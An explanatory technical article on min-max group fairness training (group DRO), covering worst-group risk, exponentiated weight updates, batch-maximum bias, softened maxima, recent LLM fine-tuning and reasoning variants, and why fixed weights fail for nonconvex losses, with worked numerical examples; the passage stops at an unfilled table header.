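# Minimising the worst group's risk: min-max fairness training with nonconvex losses

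## What does it mean to minimise the risk of the worst-off group?

Min-max fairness training fits a machine-learning model so that the group of people it serves worst fares as well as possible. Ordinary training minimises the average error over everyone in the data, so a small group can fare badly without moving that average much. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of speech recognisers, which reach high overall accuracy but make systematically more errors on minority accents. Min-max training instead minimises the largest error across groups. Machine-learning researchers mostly call it group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, and *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists uses in healthcare, recommendation systems and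 language processing. The objective is much harder to achieve than to write down, especially when the model is a neural network.

### Loss, group risk and worst-group risk

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction about one person is. It might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared distance between the prediction and the truth. The model's predictions depend on its parameters w, the numbers that training adjusts.

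Suppose the population falls into K groups. The group risk R_i(w) is the expected loss of a model with parameters w on a person drawn at random from group i. The average risk weights each group risk by that group's share of the population, and the worst-group risk takes the largest:

Φ(w) = max { R_1(w), …, R_K(w) }

Take 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and suppose only three models are available.

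| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Average risk | Worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 40% |
| Min-max | 10% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Equal error | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Ordinary training picks the top row, which is the worst of the three for group B. Moving to the min-max row means 20 fewer errors in group B but 45 more in group A, so the total rises from 85 to 110. Whether the benefit to group B justifies the extra errors is a moral question that we can't answer from the error counts alone.

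Gaps of this size occur in real models. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained an image network in the ordinary way to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The network classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly overall, but only 41.1% in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender.

The definition leaves the choice of loss open. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) describes many standard fairness measures as group risks under a suitable loss. For example, if only people whose true answer is "no" are counted, the group risk is the false-positive rate. But some choices make the objective useless. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) note in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a model that always answers "no" has a false-positive rate of zero in every group, so it solves the min-max problem for that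 measure.

### From the worst group to group weights

The min-max objective is to choose w so that Φ(w) is as small as possible. Most of the literature writes it in a second form, using group weights λ = (λ_1, …, λ_K). These are nonnegative numbers that sum to one and say how much each group counts:

min over w, max over λ, of λ_1 R_1(w) + … + λ_K R_K(w)

The two forms are equal at every w. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, so no choice of λ makes the sum larger than Φ(w), and putting all the weight on the worst group makes it equal to Φ(w). In the top row of the table, equal weights give 22.5%, and putting all the weight on B gives 40%. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as a fact about linear programmes. The sum is linear in λ, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed weights, where all the weight is on a single group. When several groups tie for worst,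 any split of the weight among them gives the same value.

Ordinary training fixes λ at the population shares. Other values of λ describe populations with the same groups in different proportions. A model with low worst-group risk therefore has low average risk in all of them, a point that *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) restates for the general case. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) used this reasoning to motivate the objective for federated learning, in which a central model trains on data that stays on users' own devices. The phones that supply the data may belong mostly to technical users, while most of the model's eventual users are not technical. Since nobody knows the eventual mixture of users, *Agnostic Federated Learning* proposed guarding against every mixture.

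The weighted form can also be read as a two-player game in which a learner chooses w to lower the weighted sum and an opponent chooses λ to raise it. In practice, training alternates between updating w and updating λ.

### Why unequal risks are allowed

Much of the fairness literature is instead about making error rates the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gave a standard version, equalized odds, which for a yes-or-no prediction requires every group to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate.

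The min-max objective has no term for the gap between groups, because some groups are harder to predict than others given the information the model has. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) gives an example with two groups whose data are unequally noisy. Up to a point, training can narrow the gap by accepting more risk for one group to lower the other's. After that, the noisier group's risk cannot fall any further, and the only way to close the rest of the gap is to make predictions worse for the other group.

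No group has a lower risk under an equal-risk model than under the min-max model. If a model gives every group the same risk c, its worst-group risk is c. The min-max model has the lowest worst-group risk of any available model, so none of its group risks exceeds c. Diana and colleagues discuss what this means for a system that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families concerned are disadvantaged, so raising the error for some of them to match the others does not help poor families at the expense of rich ones.

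Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it levelling down when a method reaches equality by performing worse for better-off groups without helping the rest. In cancer screening, this would mean missing more cancers in one group to match the rate missed in another. They argue that levelling down can rarely be justified and would rather set a minimum acceptable rate of performance for every group.

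Min-max training alone does not quite rule out levelling down, though. The last two rows of the table both have a worst-group risk of 20%, so the objective rates them equally, even though the equal-error model makes 90 more mistakes in group A. Martinez and colleagues address this by admitting only Pareto-efficient models, those for which no alternative is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Diana and colleagues cap every group's risk and minimise the average risk subject to that cap. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks ties by minimising the second-highest group risk, then the third-highest, and so on.

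None of this will satisfy someone who cares about the gap itself. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that better worst-case performance does not guarantee smaller differences between groups, and that overall accuracy can drop noticeably. The min-max model may therefore fail a law or policy that demands parity. Martinez and colleagues accept this and leave the decision to policymakers. They note that one can always start from the min-max model and raise the risk of the better-off groups until all are equal. Under their conditions, no equal-risk model in the class has a lower risk than the result.

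### Where the criterion comes from

Minimising the worst-off group's risk has the same form as the maximin rule, a long-standing rule in social choice theory, the study of how to rank outcomes for a whole society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states that, under maximin, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y exactly when the worst-off person's welfare in x is at least as high as the worst-off person's welfare in y. Because lower risk is better, maximising the minimum welfare becomes minimising the maximum risk. Leximin, the tie-breaking version of maximin, corresponds to the lexicographic repair above.

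The entry treats maximin as a version of the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) stresses that the principle concerns how well off people are in absolute terms. Hashimoto and colleagues treated predictive accuracy as a resource to share out and called their method a direct instantiation of Rawls's theory.

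Min-max fairness borrows only loosely from Rawls, who was writing about income, wealth and positions of authority under a society's basic economic institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he also came to believe that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle, and his main argument for it rested on reciprocity between the better and the worse off.

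Maximin only makes sense if welfare levels can be compared between people, but the same 20% error rate may do far more damage in one group than in another. Group risk is also an average within each group. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes the result as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, so a person whom the model serves terribly gets no protection if the rest of their group does well. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists strict equality, extra weight for the worse off, and a threshold that every group must meet as alternatives to maximin.

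The criterion entered machine learning through a few papers that addressed different problems. Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned with a feedback loop in which people whom a system serves badly stop using it, their group shrinks in the data, and the next model serves those who remain even worse. In one of their simulations, two groups of equal size begin with similar, high accuracy, but chance fluctuations come to favour one group, and after 500 rounds of retraining almost no data comes from the other. They assumed that group membership is unknown, so they minimised the worst-case risk over all distributions close to the observed data, which gives an upper bound on the risk of any group that is not too small.

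Mohri and colleagues assumed known groups and gave a small example of how averaging can disadvantage a group. The right answer is always "yes" in one group and a coin flip in the other. The model cannot tell the groups apart. Trained on an equal mixture, the best model assigns "yes" a probability of 3/4. Under cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the group risks are then 0.288 and 0.837. The min-max model assigns 1/2 and gives both groups a risk of 0.693. Unlimited data would not change either result. The predictable group's risk more than doubles so that the other's can fall by 0.14, to the lowest risk any model could reach on coin flips. Some rival criteria subtract this minimum from each group's risk before comparing them, including the minimax regret discussed in *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026).

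Mohri and colleagues called their criterion "good-intent fairness" and were clear about its limits. Min-max training corrects how a model fits its data but doesn't change the data. If the salaries in a training set reflect discrimination against women, a model with low risk for women reproduces those salaries accurately.

Sagawa and colleagues then applied group DRO to large neural networks, assuming that group labels were available during training but not afterwards. Diana and colleagues count not needing the labels after training as an advantage of the min-max approach, because the law can forbid using a protected attribute as an input in fields such as credit and insurance.

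### Convexity, gradients and samples

A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If no small move from a point lowers a convex function, then no other point has a lower value. The maximum of several convex functions is also convex, so if every group risk is convex in w, so is Φ. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) uses this convexity to find the exact optimum for linear regression with squared loss. It adds a variable t, requires every group's loss to be at most t, and minimises t with a standard solver.

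A nonconvex loss can have several local minima, so when no small step improves it, training may only have reached a poor one. Neural networks are nonconvex in their parameters w even with a standard loss. Martinez and colleagues point out that cross-entropy is convex in the model's outputs; the nonconvexity arises because the outputs depend on w in a complicated way. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) observes that most theoretical guarantees still cover only the convex case, although the methods matter most in deep learning.

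Training adjusts the model's parameters using gradients. The gradient of a risk is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and a small step against the gradient lowers the risk. Computing the exact gradient is too slow because it requires every person in the data, so training uses a stochastic gradient, which is the gradient of the loss on a few people drawn at random. This estimate is noisy, but it equals the exact gradient on average.

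The largest of several noisy risk estimates tends to exceed the largest true risk, so estimating Φ from samples gives a biased result. The weighted form avoids this bias. For fixed λ, its gradient in w is the weighted sum of the groups' gradients, and its slope in λ_i is R_i(w). Random members of each group give unbiased estimates of both.

Those true risks can't be measured directly, because a group is a whole distribution of people, including those the model will be used on later, and training has only n_i examples from it. The usual substitute is the average loss over those examples, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) states the objective as the largest of these group averages. Sample sizes can be very uneven. Sagawa and colleagues built a training set of 4,795 bird photographs, of which only 56 show waterbirds against a land background. An error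 rate of 20% measured on 56 fresh examples has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 1,387 examples, the size of the smallest group in their celebrity photographs, it is about 1 point. A model may also do far better on the 56 photographs it trained on than on new ones from the same group.

### A two-group example

An example with one parameter and two groups shows the difficulty. Suppose everyone in group A has the value 1, everyone in group B has the value −1, and the model predicts the same number w for everyone. Hashimoto and colleagues used this set-up with squared loss, which makes the group risks (w−1)² and (w+1)². If A is 90% of the population, average risk is lowest at w = 0.8, where A's risk is 0.04 and B's is 3.24. Worst-group risk is lowest at w = 0, where both groups have a risk of 1. Both objectives are convex and easy to minimise.

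Now replace the squared loss with one that levels off:

R_A(w) = 1 − exp(−(w−1)²)

R_B(w) = 1 − exp(−(w+1)²)

Statisticians call this curve the Welsch loss, and the formula in *A Power Transform* (2025) matches it when the scale is 1/√2. The loss is used in robust regression, where, as *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination* (2024) explains, it gives almost no weight to points far from the fit. That is sensible when those points are faulty measurements, but here they are the members of the other group.

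| w | R_A(w) | R_B(w) | Average, equal groups | Worst-group risk Φ(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.491 | 0.982 |
| −0.5 | 0.895 | 0.221 | 0.558 | 0.895 |
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.895 | 0.558 | 0.895 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.491 | 0.982 |

The min-max solution is w = 0, where both groups have risk 1 − exp(−1) ≈ 0.632. If w is positive, it is more than one unit from B's value, so R_B exceeds 0.632. If w is negative, R_A exceeds 0.632 for the same reason. The larger of the two risks is Φ(w) = 1 − exp(−(1+|w|)²), which grows as w moves away from zero in either direction.

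The average, by contrast, is highest at w = 0 among the values in the table. It falls towards either end, where the model fits one group almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. With squared loss and equal groups, minimising the average would give w = 0, but here it does not, even with different fixed weights.

The shape of the curves explains this. Each one bends upwards only within about 0.71 of its group's own value. Beyond that it bends downwards and gradually flattens, and w = 0 is a distance of 1 from both groups' values. At w = 1, group B's risk is 0.982, close to the maximum of 1, but its slope is only 0.073, about a tenth of its slope at w = 0. At w = 0, the slopes are −0.736 for A and +0.736 for B. Since neither is zero, a step that follows either group's gradient alone moves w away from the solution. The slopes also have opposite signs, so any small move that lowers one group's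 risk raises the other's.

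## How are the model and the group weights trained together?

In the two-group example, a step that follows either group's gradient alone moves the model away from the solution. Training therefore has to mix the groups' gradients and find the mixture as it goes. The standard method is the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, which adjusts the group weights slightly after each measurement of the loss, then updates the model using the new weights.

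### The exponential update

The algorithm starts with equal group weights and repeats five steps:

1. Draw a group g at random, giving every group the same chance, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the current model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the weight λ_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a positive step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
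5. Move w a small step against the gradient of the loss on that example, scaled by λ_g.

Steps 3 and 4 are known as exponentiated gradient ascent. The derivative of the weighted sum with respect to λ_i is R_i, so plain gradient ascent would add a multiple of each group's risk to its weight. The weights would then sum to more than one, and correcting the total could reduce some of them to zero. Multiplying each weight by an exponential instead keeps them all positive.

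Suppose three groups have risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and equal starting weights, with η = 1, and that, for simplicity, the algorithm measures all three risks at once.

| Group | Risk | Old weight | exp(risk) | Old weight × exp(risk) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.333 | 1.221 | 0.407 | 0.278 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 1.350 | 0.450 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.333 | 1.822 | 0.607 | 0.415 |

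The next step on w gives group C's gradient about one and a half times the weight of A's. If the risks stayed the same, ten such updates to the group weights would put 94% of the weight on C, and the weighted risk would rise from 0.367 to 0.579, close to the worst-group risk of 0.6.

The weights fluctuate more when the algorithm draws one group per step. If it draws A first, A's weight rises from 0.333 to 0.379, even though A has the lowest risk. But if the model barely changes, the weights return to 0.278, 0.307 and 0.415 after the algorithm has drawn each group once, because the order of the multiplications doesn't matter.

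Giving every group the same chance of being drawn, whatever its size, also makes the step on w correct. On average, the step follows the gradient of the weighted sum divided by K, and the step size accounts for the factor 1/K. If the algorithm instead drew people in proportion to the population, large groups would have more influence than their weights give them.

The weights depend on past losses as well as current ones. The logarithm of the ratio between two groups' weights is η times the accumulated difference between their losses. A group that had the highest risk for a long time therefore keeps a high weight for a while after its risk drops below the others'. The weights can overshoot and swing back, and extrapolated weights are meant to fix this.

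Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images or 32 pairs of sentences rather than single examples. The run time was within 5% of ordinary training, since most of the time goes to computing the loss and its gradient. For convex losses, they proved a bound on how far the worst-group risk of the model parameters, averaged over T steps, is expected to be from the optimum. The bound shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. It also grows slightly faster than the number of groups, because each draw gives information about only one group. For neural networks they had only experimental evidence, and the gains on new examples depended on strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

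### Picking the worst group outright

An earlier algorithm, from *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019), changed the weights in jumps. It was meant to train a language model that predicts text well on every topic, so the groups were topics rather than people. The algorithm kept an average of all the losses so far for each topic. At each step it went through the topics from highest average loss to lowest, giving each as much weight as a cap allowed until the weights added up to one. The cap was the topic's share of the data divided by a constant α. With α = 0.2, a topic with a 10% share could receive at most half the weight, so two such topics could take all of it. Without a cap, all the weight would go to the worst topic.

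Sagawa and colleagues found this approach unstable in some settings and considered their gradual update important for stability. The instability probably arises because a tiny change in the losses can reverse the weights. Suppose two groups have average losses of 0.501 and 0.500 and there is no cap. The first group gets all the weight, but a few high-loss examples from the second would shift it all to the second and completely change the gradient for w. In the exponential update with η = 1, a loss difference of 0.001 changes the ratio of the weights by only 0.1%. Averaging losses over the whole history makes reversals rarer as training goes on, but the average then partly reflects earlier versions of the model.

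A gradual update can still put nearly all the weight on one group if that group's loss can't fall any further. Oren and colleagues found this with long news stories, which are hard for any model to predict. To correct for it, they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that topic. They made the estimate with a simple model that uses only pairs of neighbouring words. They tested the method on a mixture of 10% restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and 90% newswire, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Ordinary training on the mixture gave a perplexity of 43 on reviews, compared with 32 for a model trained on reviews alone. Their method reduced the 43 by 5.5 points.

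### Why a small batch cannot show the maximum

A seemingly simpler method would drop the weights and take a step that lowers the largest risk estimated from the current batch. This would be reasonable if each step used all the data, but in a small batch the upward bias mentioned earlier can be considerable.

Suppose two groups both have a true risk of 0.5, and each estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The larger estimate is 0.4 when both errors are negative, which has probability 1/4, and 0.6 otherwise. Its expected value is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.55, although the true maximum is 0.5.

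Averaging this number over more batches only gives a more precise estimate of 0.55. Larger batches reduce the bias. Four times as many examples would roughly halve the errors, and with errors of ±0.05 the expected maximum is 0.525. More groups make the bias worse. With ten groups instead of two, the expected maximum at the original batch size is almost 0.6.

A batch can also make the wrong group look worst. If the true risks are 0.5 and 0.55 and the errors are again ±0.1, the lower-risk group looks worse in a quarter of batches. Sometimes a group is missing from the batch. Blond men are the smallest group in the celebrity training set; a random batch of 128 photographs contains about one on average, and a third of such batches contain none.

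The exponential update avoids most of this bias. Apart from a shift common to all groups, the logarithm of a group's weight changes by a running sum of the group's losses, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The step on w is still slightly biased because the algorithm updates λ_g with the same example that it then uses to update w, which gives an example with an unusually high loss slightly too much weight. This effect is small when η is small.

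Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, study the same kind of bias in recommender systems. Their groups are categories or sellers of items, such as film genres, not users. They aim to keep the worst-off group's loss below a limit, and show that this amounts to minimising a weighted sum of the groups' total losses, each first raised to a power greater than one.

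Applying the power batch by batch gives the wrong answer. Suppose the power is 2 and a group's loss is 3 in one batch and 1 in another. The objective on the full data is (3 + 1)² = 16, but squaring each batch's loss separately gives only 9 + 1 = 10. This is an underestimate, whereas the two-group example gave an overestimate, because this example adds the losses instead of averaging them. With averaging, the mean of the squares is 5, which is more than 4, the square of the mean loss. Xu and colleagues call the discrepancy a Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality about averages of curved functions. In their simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, training ended further from the optimum when batches were smaller or there were more groups.

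FairDual, the method of Xu and colleagues, again uses group weights. The weighted sums of losses from each batch add up correctly across batches, and the method adjusts the weights from one batch to the next using a smoothed gradient. Xu and colleagues state that the remaining gap shrinks like 1/√B, where B is the batch size, if the learning rate for the weights is also of order 1/√B. Their printed inequality doesn't support this, because one of its terms is a constant divided by the learning rate, and that term grows with B if the learning rate shrinks like 1/√B.

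The experiments are more encouraging. One used a news-reading dataset and a recommender built on a large language model. It measured the ranking score that went to the worst-off 20% of groups in lists of five items, which was 1.63% with no fairness weighting, 2.25% with the best rival method and 2.82% with FairDual. FairDual was also the most accurate. On an Amazon books dataset the gain was smaller, from 8.44% to 8.90%. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from removing the batch bias, but in simulation FairDual's gap stayed nearly constant as batches shrank.

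### A softened maximum

Another way to keep the weights from jumping to one group is to charge a price for moving them away from equality. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*

, a 2026 paper on training speech models, does this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights, Σ λ_i log(Kλ_i). This quantity is zero when all the weights are equal and reaches log K when one group has all the weight. With a penalty of strength ν, the inner problem becomes:

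max over λ of Σ λ_i R_i − ν Σ λ_i log(Kλ_i)

At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one group to another brings no gain, so R_i − ν log(Kλ_i) must have the same value for every group. Call this value S. Solving for the weights gives λ_i = exp((R_i − S)/ν)/K, and since the weights add up to one:

S = ν log( (1/K) Σ exp(R_i/ν) )

S is also the value of the whole penalised objective, because that objective is a weighted average of terms that all equal S. S is a softened version of the worst-group risk Φ. None of the K exponentials is larger than exp(Φ/ν), so S is at most Φ. Their sum is at least exp(Φ/ν), so S is at least Φ − ν log K. S therefore underestimates Φ by at most ν log K.

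For the three groups with risks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6:

| ν | Weights on A, B and C | S | Φ − S | Error bound ν log K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278, 0.307, 0.415 | 0.381 | 0.219 | 1.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.017, 0.047, 0.936 | 0.497 | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| 0.01 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.589 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The weights in the top row are the same as in the worked update, because one exponential step of size η from equal weights gives exactly the best weights for ν = 1/η.

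A small ν makes S accurate but makes the weights sensitive to noise. An error of 0.1 in one group's measured risk multiplies its weight relative to the others by exp(0.1/ν). This factor is 1.1 at ν = 1, 2.7 at ν = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ν = 0.01. As ν approaches zero, the rule puts all the weight on the worst group. Softening also removes the kinks in Φ where two groups tie for worst, so S has a gradient wherever the group risks do.

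### STaR-DRO: steadier weights for fine-tuning

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) adapts the exponential update to fine-tuning large language models. The models label passages in messages between patients and clinicians. The nine groups in the main comparison are types of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision, rather than groups of patients.

They criticised the standard update on four grounds. Many batches contain few or no examples of a rare group, so the weight updates are noisy. Every group keeps some weight, even one the model already handles well. The weights can vary so much that they destabilise the updates to w. Because the weights sum to one, raising a hard group's weight lowers the weight of easier groups that are still useful for training.

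To reduce noise, STaR-DRO replaces each group's batch loss with a moving average, which blends the new loss with earlier ones. It then divides the result by the average across the groups in the batch, so that high losses from early in training don't dominate. It also uses a different update rule, based on Tsallis entropy, that lets weights fall to exactly zero. In its simplest form, the rule adds the rescaled losses to the weights, subtracts the same threshold from all of them and sets negative results to zero. With a step size of 1, the three groups in the worked example would get weights of 0, 0.09 and 0.91. The experiments used settings that move the weights far more slowly.

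The last change turns the weights into bounded multipliers on the loss. A group with no more than an equal share of the weight gets a multiplier of 1, so even a group with zero weight stays in training. Above an equal share, the multiplier rises towards a ceiling, which was between 10 and 30 in the experiments. Easy groups still lose some influence because the method divides the batch's total weighted loss by the sum of the multipliers, so Fodeh and colleagues are only partly right that it emphasises hard groups without suppressing easy ones. If three groups supply one example each and have multipliers of 1, 1 and 9, each easy group supplies one eleventh of the total weight instead of one third.

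The experiments used 448 messages for training and 752 for testing, with four sizes of the Llama language model. The table gives the F1 score for the nine types of communication. F1 is measured out of 100 and combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the model finds.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
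| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Standard group DRO made the three smaller models worse. STaR-DRO improved the three larger ones by one to just over two points and barely changed the smallest, although the paper reports an improvement at all four sizes. With STaR-DRO, the validation loss averaged over groups was 21.3% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8% lower than with standard group DRO.

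In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain seems to have had little to do with rare groups. Their average loss was almost the same under STaR-DRO (0.2855) as under standard group DRO (0.2862), while the average loss for frequent groups was lower under STaR-DRO (0.3086, compared with 0.3317). The researchers also removed the moving average, the rescaling and the bounded multipliers one at a time. Each removal raised the average group loss above that of standard group DRO, so the parts seem to depend on one another. They kept the new update rule in all of these tests, so we can't tell from them whether allowing zero weights matters.

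### Group weights for reasoning models

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses group weights in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts maths problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. It groups problems with similar recent success rates, so problems change groups as the model improves, unlike people in a demographic group. The lowest group has a low success rate by definition, so the model makes progress by moving problems out of that group rather than by lowering its risk.

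The first method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a moving average of each bin's mean loss and weights the bin by the exponential of that average, with limits on both the average and the weight. The moving average is meant to make the weights less sensitive to noise. Using the mean loss rather than the total prevents common bins from dominating just because they are larger.

This rule is closely related to the softened maximum. With the KL penalty, the exponential update multiplies the logarithm of each old weight by 1 − ην before adding ηR_i. Apart from the normalisation, the logarithm of the weight is then a moving average of the group's risk, divided by ν, so old losses fade instead of accumulating. Panaganti and colleagues derive their own softened maximum with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Their version lacks the factor 1/K, so it lies above Φ by at most ν log K instead of below it,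 but the weights and gradients are the same.

A separate method, Rollout-GDRO, aims to reduce noise in the gradient by varying how many attempts the model makes at each problem, while keeping the average at four. Under a simple model of that noise, the best number of attempts per problem in a bin is proportional to the square root of the bin's gradient variance. Two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9 would then get two and six attempts per problem.

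The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 14,000 maths problems. The baseline was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples problems uniformly and attempts each the same number of times. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
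| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains of five to seven points are sizeable, but they are in overall scores from each run's best checkpoint, not in worst-group results. Some of the gain could also come from Prompt-GDRO applying its weights without renormalising them, which changes the overall size of the training steps.

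A smaller study on the MATH benchmark measured the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt. It was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO that uses fixed classes, and 39.6% with the moving average. The weights collapsed onto about 12 groups in the fixed-class version, compared with about 24 with the moving average, which is consistent with smoothing making the weights more stable.

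Prompt-GDRO may not give the most weight to the problems the model does worst on. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero, just as when every attempt succeeds, so a high failure rate need not produce a high loss. Early in training, Prompt-GDRO gave more weight to problems with higher success rates than the typical training problem. Panaganti and colleagues see this as a focus on what the model is ready to learn. That may be a good way to teach mathematics, but a min-max objective over failure rates would put the weight on the bin with the lowest success rate.

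*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), whose groups are different reasoning tasks, also treats the GRPO loss as a misleading guide and instead sets the weights by the model's rewards on each task. Strict worst-task weighting can still let a single task dominate training, so the paper uses a more flexible objective that includes it as the extreme case.

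## Why can no fixed set of group weights replace the min-max problem?

The methods in the previous section all change the group weights during training. It would be simpler to choose the weights once and then minimise the weighted loss. If every group risk is convex, some choice of weights lets this approach solve the min-max problem, but otherwise there may be no such choice.

### Why fixed weights can work for convex losses

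For any fixed weights λ, the lowest weighted risk that a model can achieve is at most the min-max value, because the min-max model's weighted risk is at most its worst-group risk. Maximising this lowest weighted risk over λ gives the max-min value. The duality gap is the min-max value minus the max-min value.

With squared loss, the two-group example has no gap. The weighted risk λ_A(w−1)² + λ_B(w+1)² is lowest at w = λ_A − λ_B, where it equals 4λ_Aλ_B. This minimum is largest at equal weights, where w = 0 and the risk is 1. These are the min-max solution and its worst-group risk.

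A plot of the two groups' risks shows why this holds for convex risks in general. Each model is a point, with group A's risk on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. Models with the same weighted risk lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights, so minimising the weighted risk means sliding that line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching an available point. Models with a worst-group risk of at most c lie in a square of side c, and the min-max model is where the smallest such square touches the available points. If the risks are convex, the available points and everything above or to the right of them form a convex set, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A straight line can then pass between the square and the set, touching both at the min-max model, and its slope gives the weights. Sagawa and colleagues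 proved the general version for continuous convex losses and a closed, bounded, convex set of parameters.

Even if the min-max model minimises the weighted risk for some fixed weights, it may not be the only minimiser. Suppose the two groups' risks are R_A(w) = (1+w)/2 and R_B(w) = (1−w)/2, with w between −1 and 1. With equal weights, the weighted risk is 0.5 for every w, so training could stop at w = 1, where group A's risk is 1, instead of at the min-max solution w = 0, where both risks are 0.5.

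### The gap in the two-group example

With the loss that levels off, the min-max solution is still w = 0, with a risk of 0.632 in both groups. The two groups' risks have equal and opposite slopes there, so only equal weights make the slopes cancel. But the second derivative of the equally weighted risk at w = 0 is −2/e, or about −0.74, so w = 0 is a local maximum of that weighted risk.

| Weight on A | Best w | Risk in A | Risk in B | Weighted risk |
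|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.99 | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.245 |
| 0.4 | −0.97 | 0.980 | 0.001 | 0.392 |
| 0.5 | −0.96 | 0.978 | 0.002 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.978 | 0.490 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.392 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.981 | 0.245 |

The minimum weighted risk is largest at equal weights, where it is 0.490. The min-max risk is 0.632, so the duality gap is 0.632 − 0.490 = 0.142. For any fixed weights, the model that minimises the weighted risk has a worst-group risk of at least 0.978.

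In the picture, w = 0 is the point (0.632, 0.632). The straight line between the two best models for equal weights passes through (0.490, 0.490), which is closer to the origin. The curve of available models bulges outwards between those two models, so a sliding line always touches it near one of the ends. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes the same point about models trained on several tasks, where weighted sums find only the convex part of the trade-off curve. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that fixed weights can miss some of the best trade-offs even for two-layer linear networks.

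### What this means for tuning the weights

A common way to choose weights is to train a model at each of several settings and keep the model with the lowest worst-group risk. In the example, every setting gives almost the same high worst-group risk. A finer search doesn't help, because the best model jumps from w = −0.96 to w = 0.96 as the weight on A passes 0.5. Someone tuning a real model might see a small change in the weights reverse which group the model serves badly.

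Knowing the right weights in advance wouldn't help either. Only equal weights make w = 0 a stationary point, and minimising the equally weighted risk leads away from it. For convex losses the right weights exist, but Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding them means solving the max-min problem, which is no easier than group DRO.

Fixed weights still give a lower bound on the worst-group risk. The lowest equally weighted risk is 0.490, so no model in the class can have a worst-group risk below that. This bound is guaranteed only if training has found the true minimum.

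Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a popular fixed weighting that counts every group equally, whatever its size. They used the bird and celebrity photographs and MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
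|---|---|---|---|
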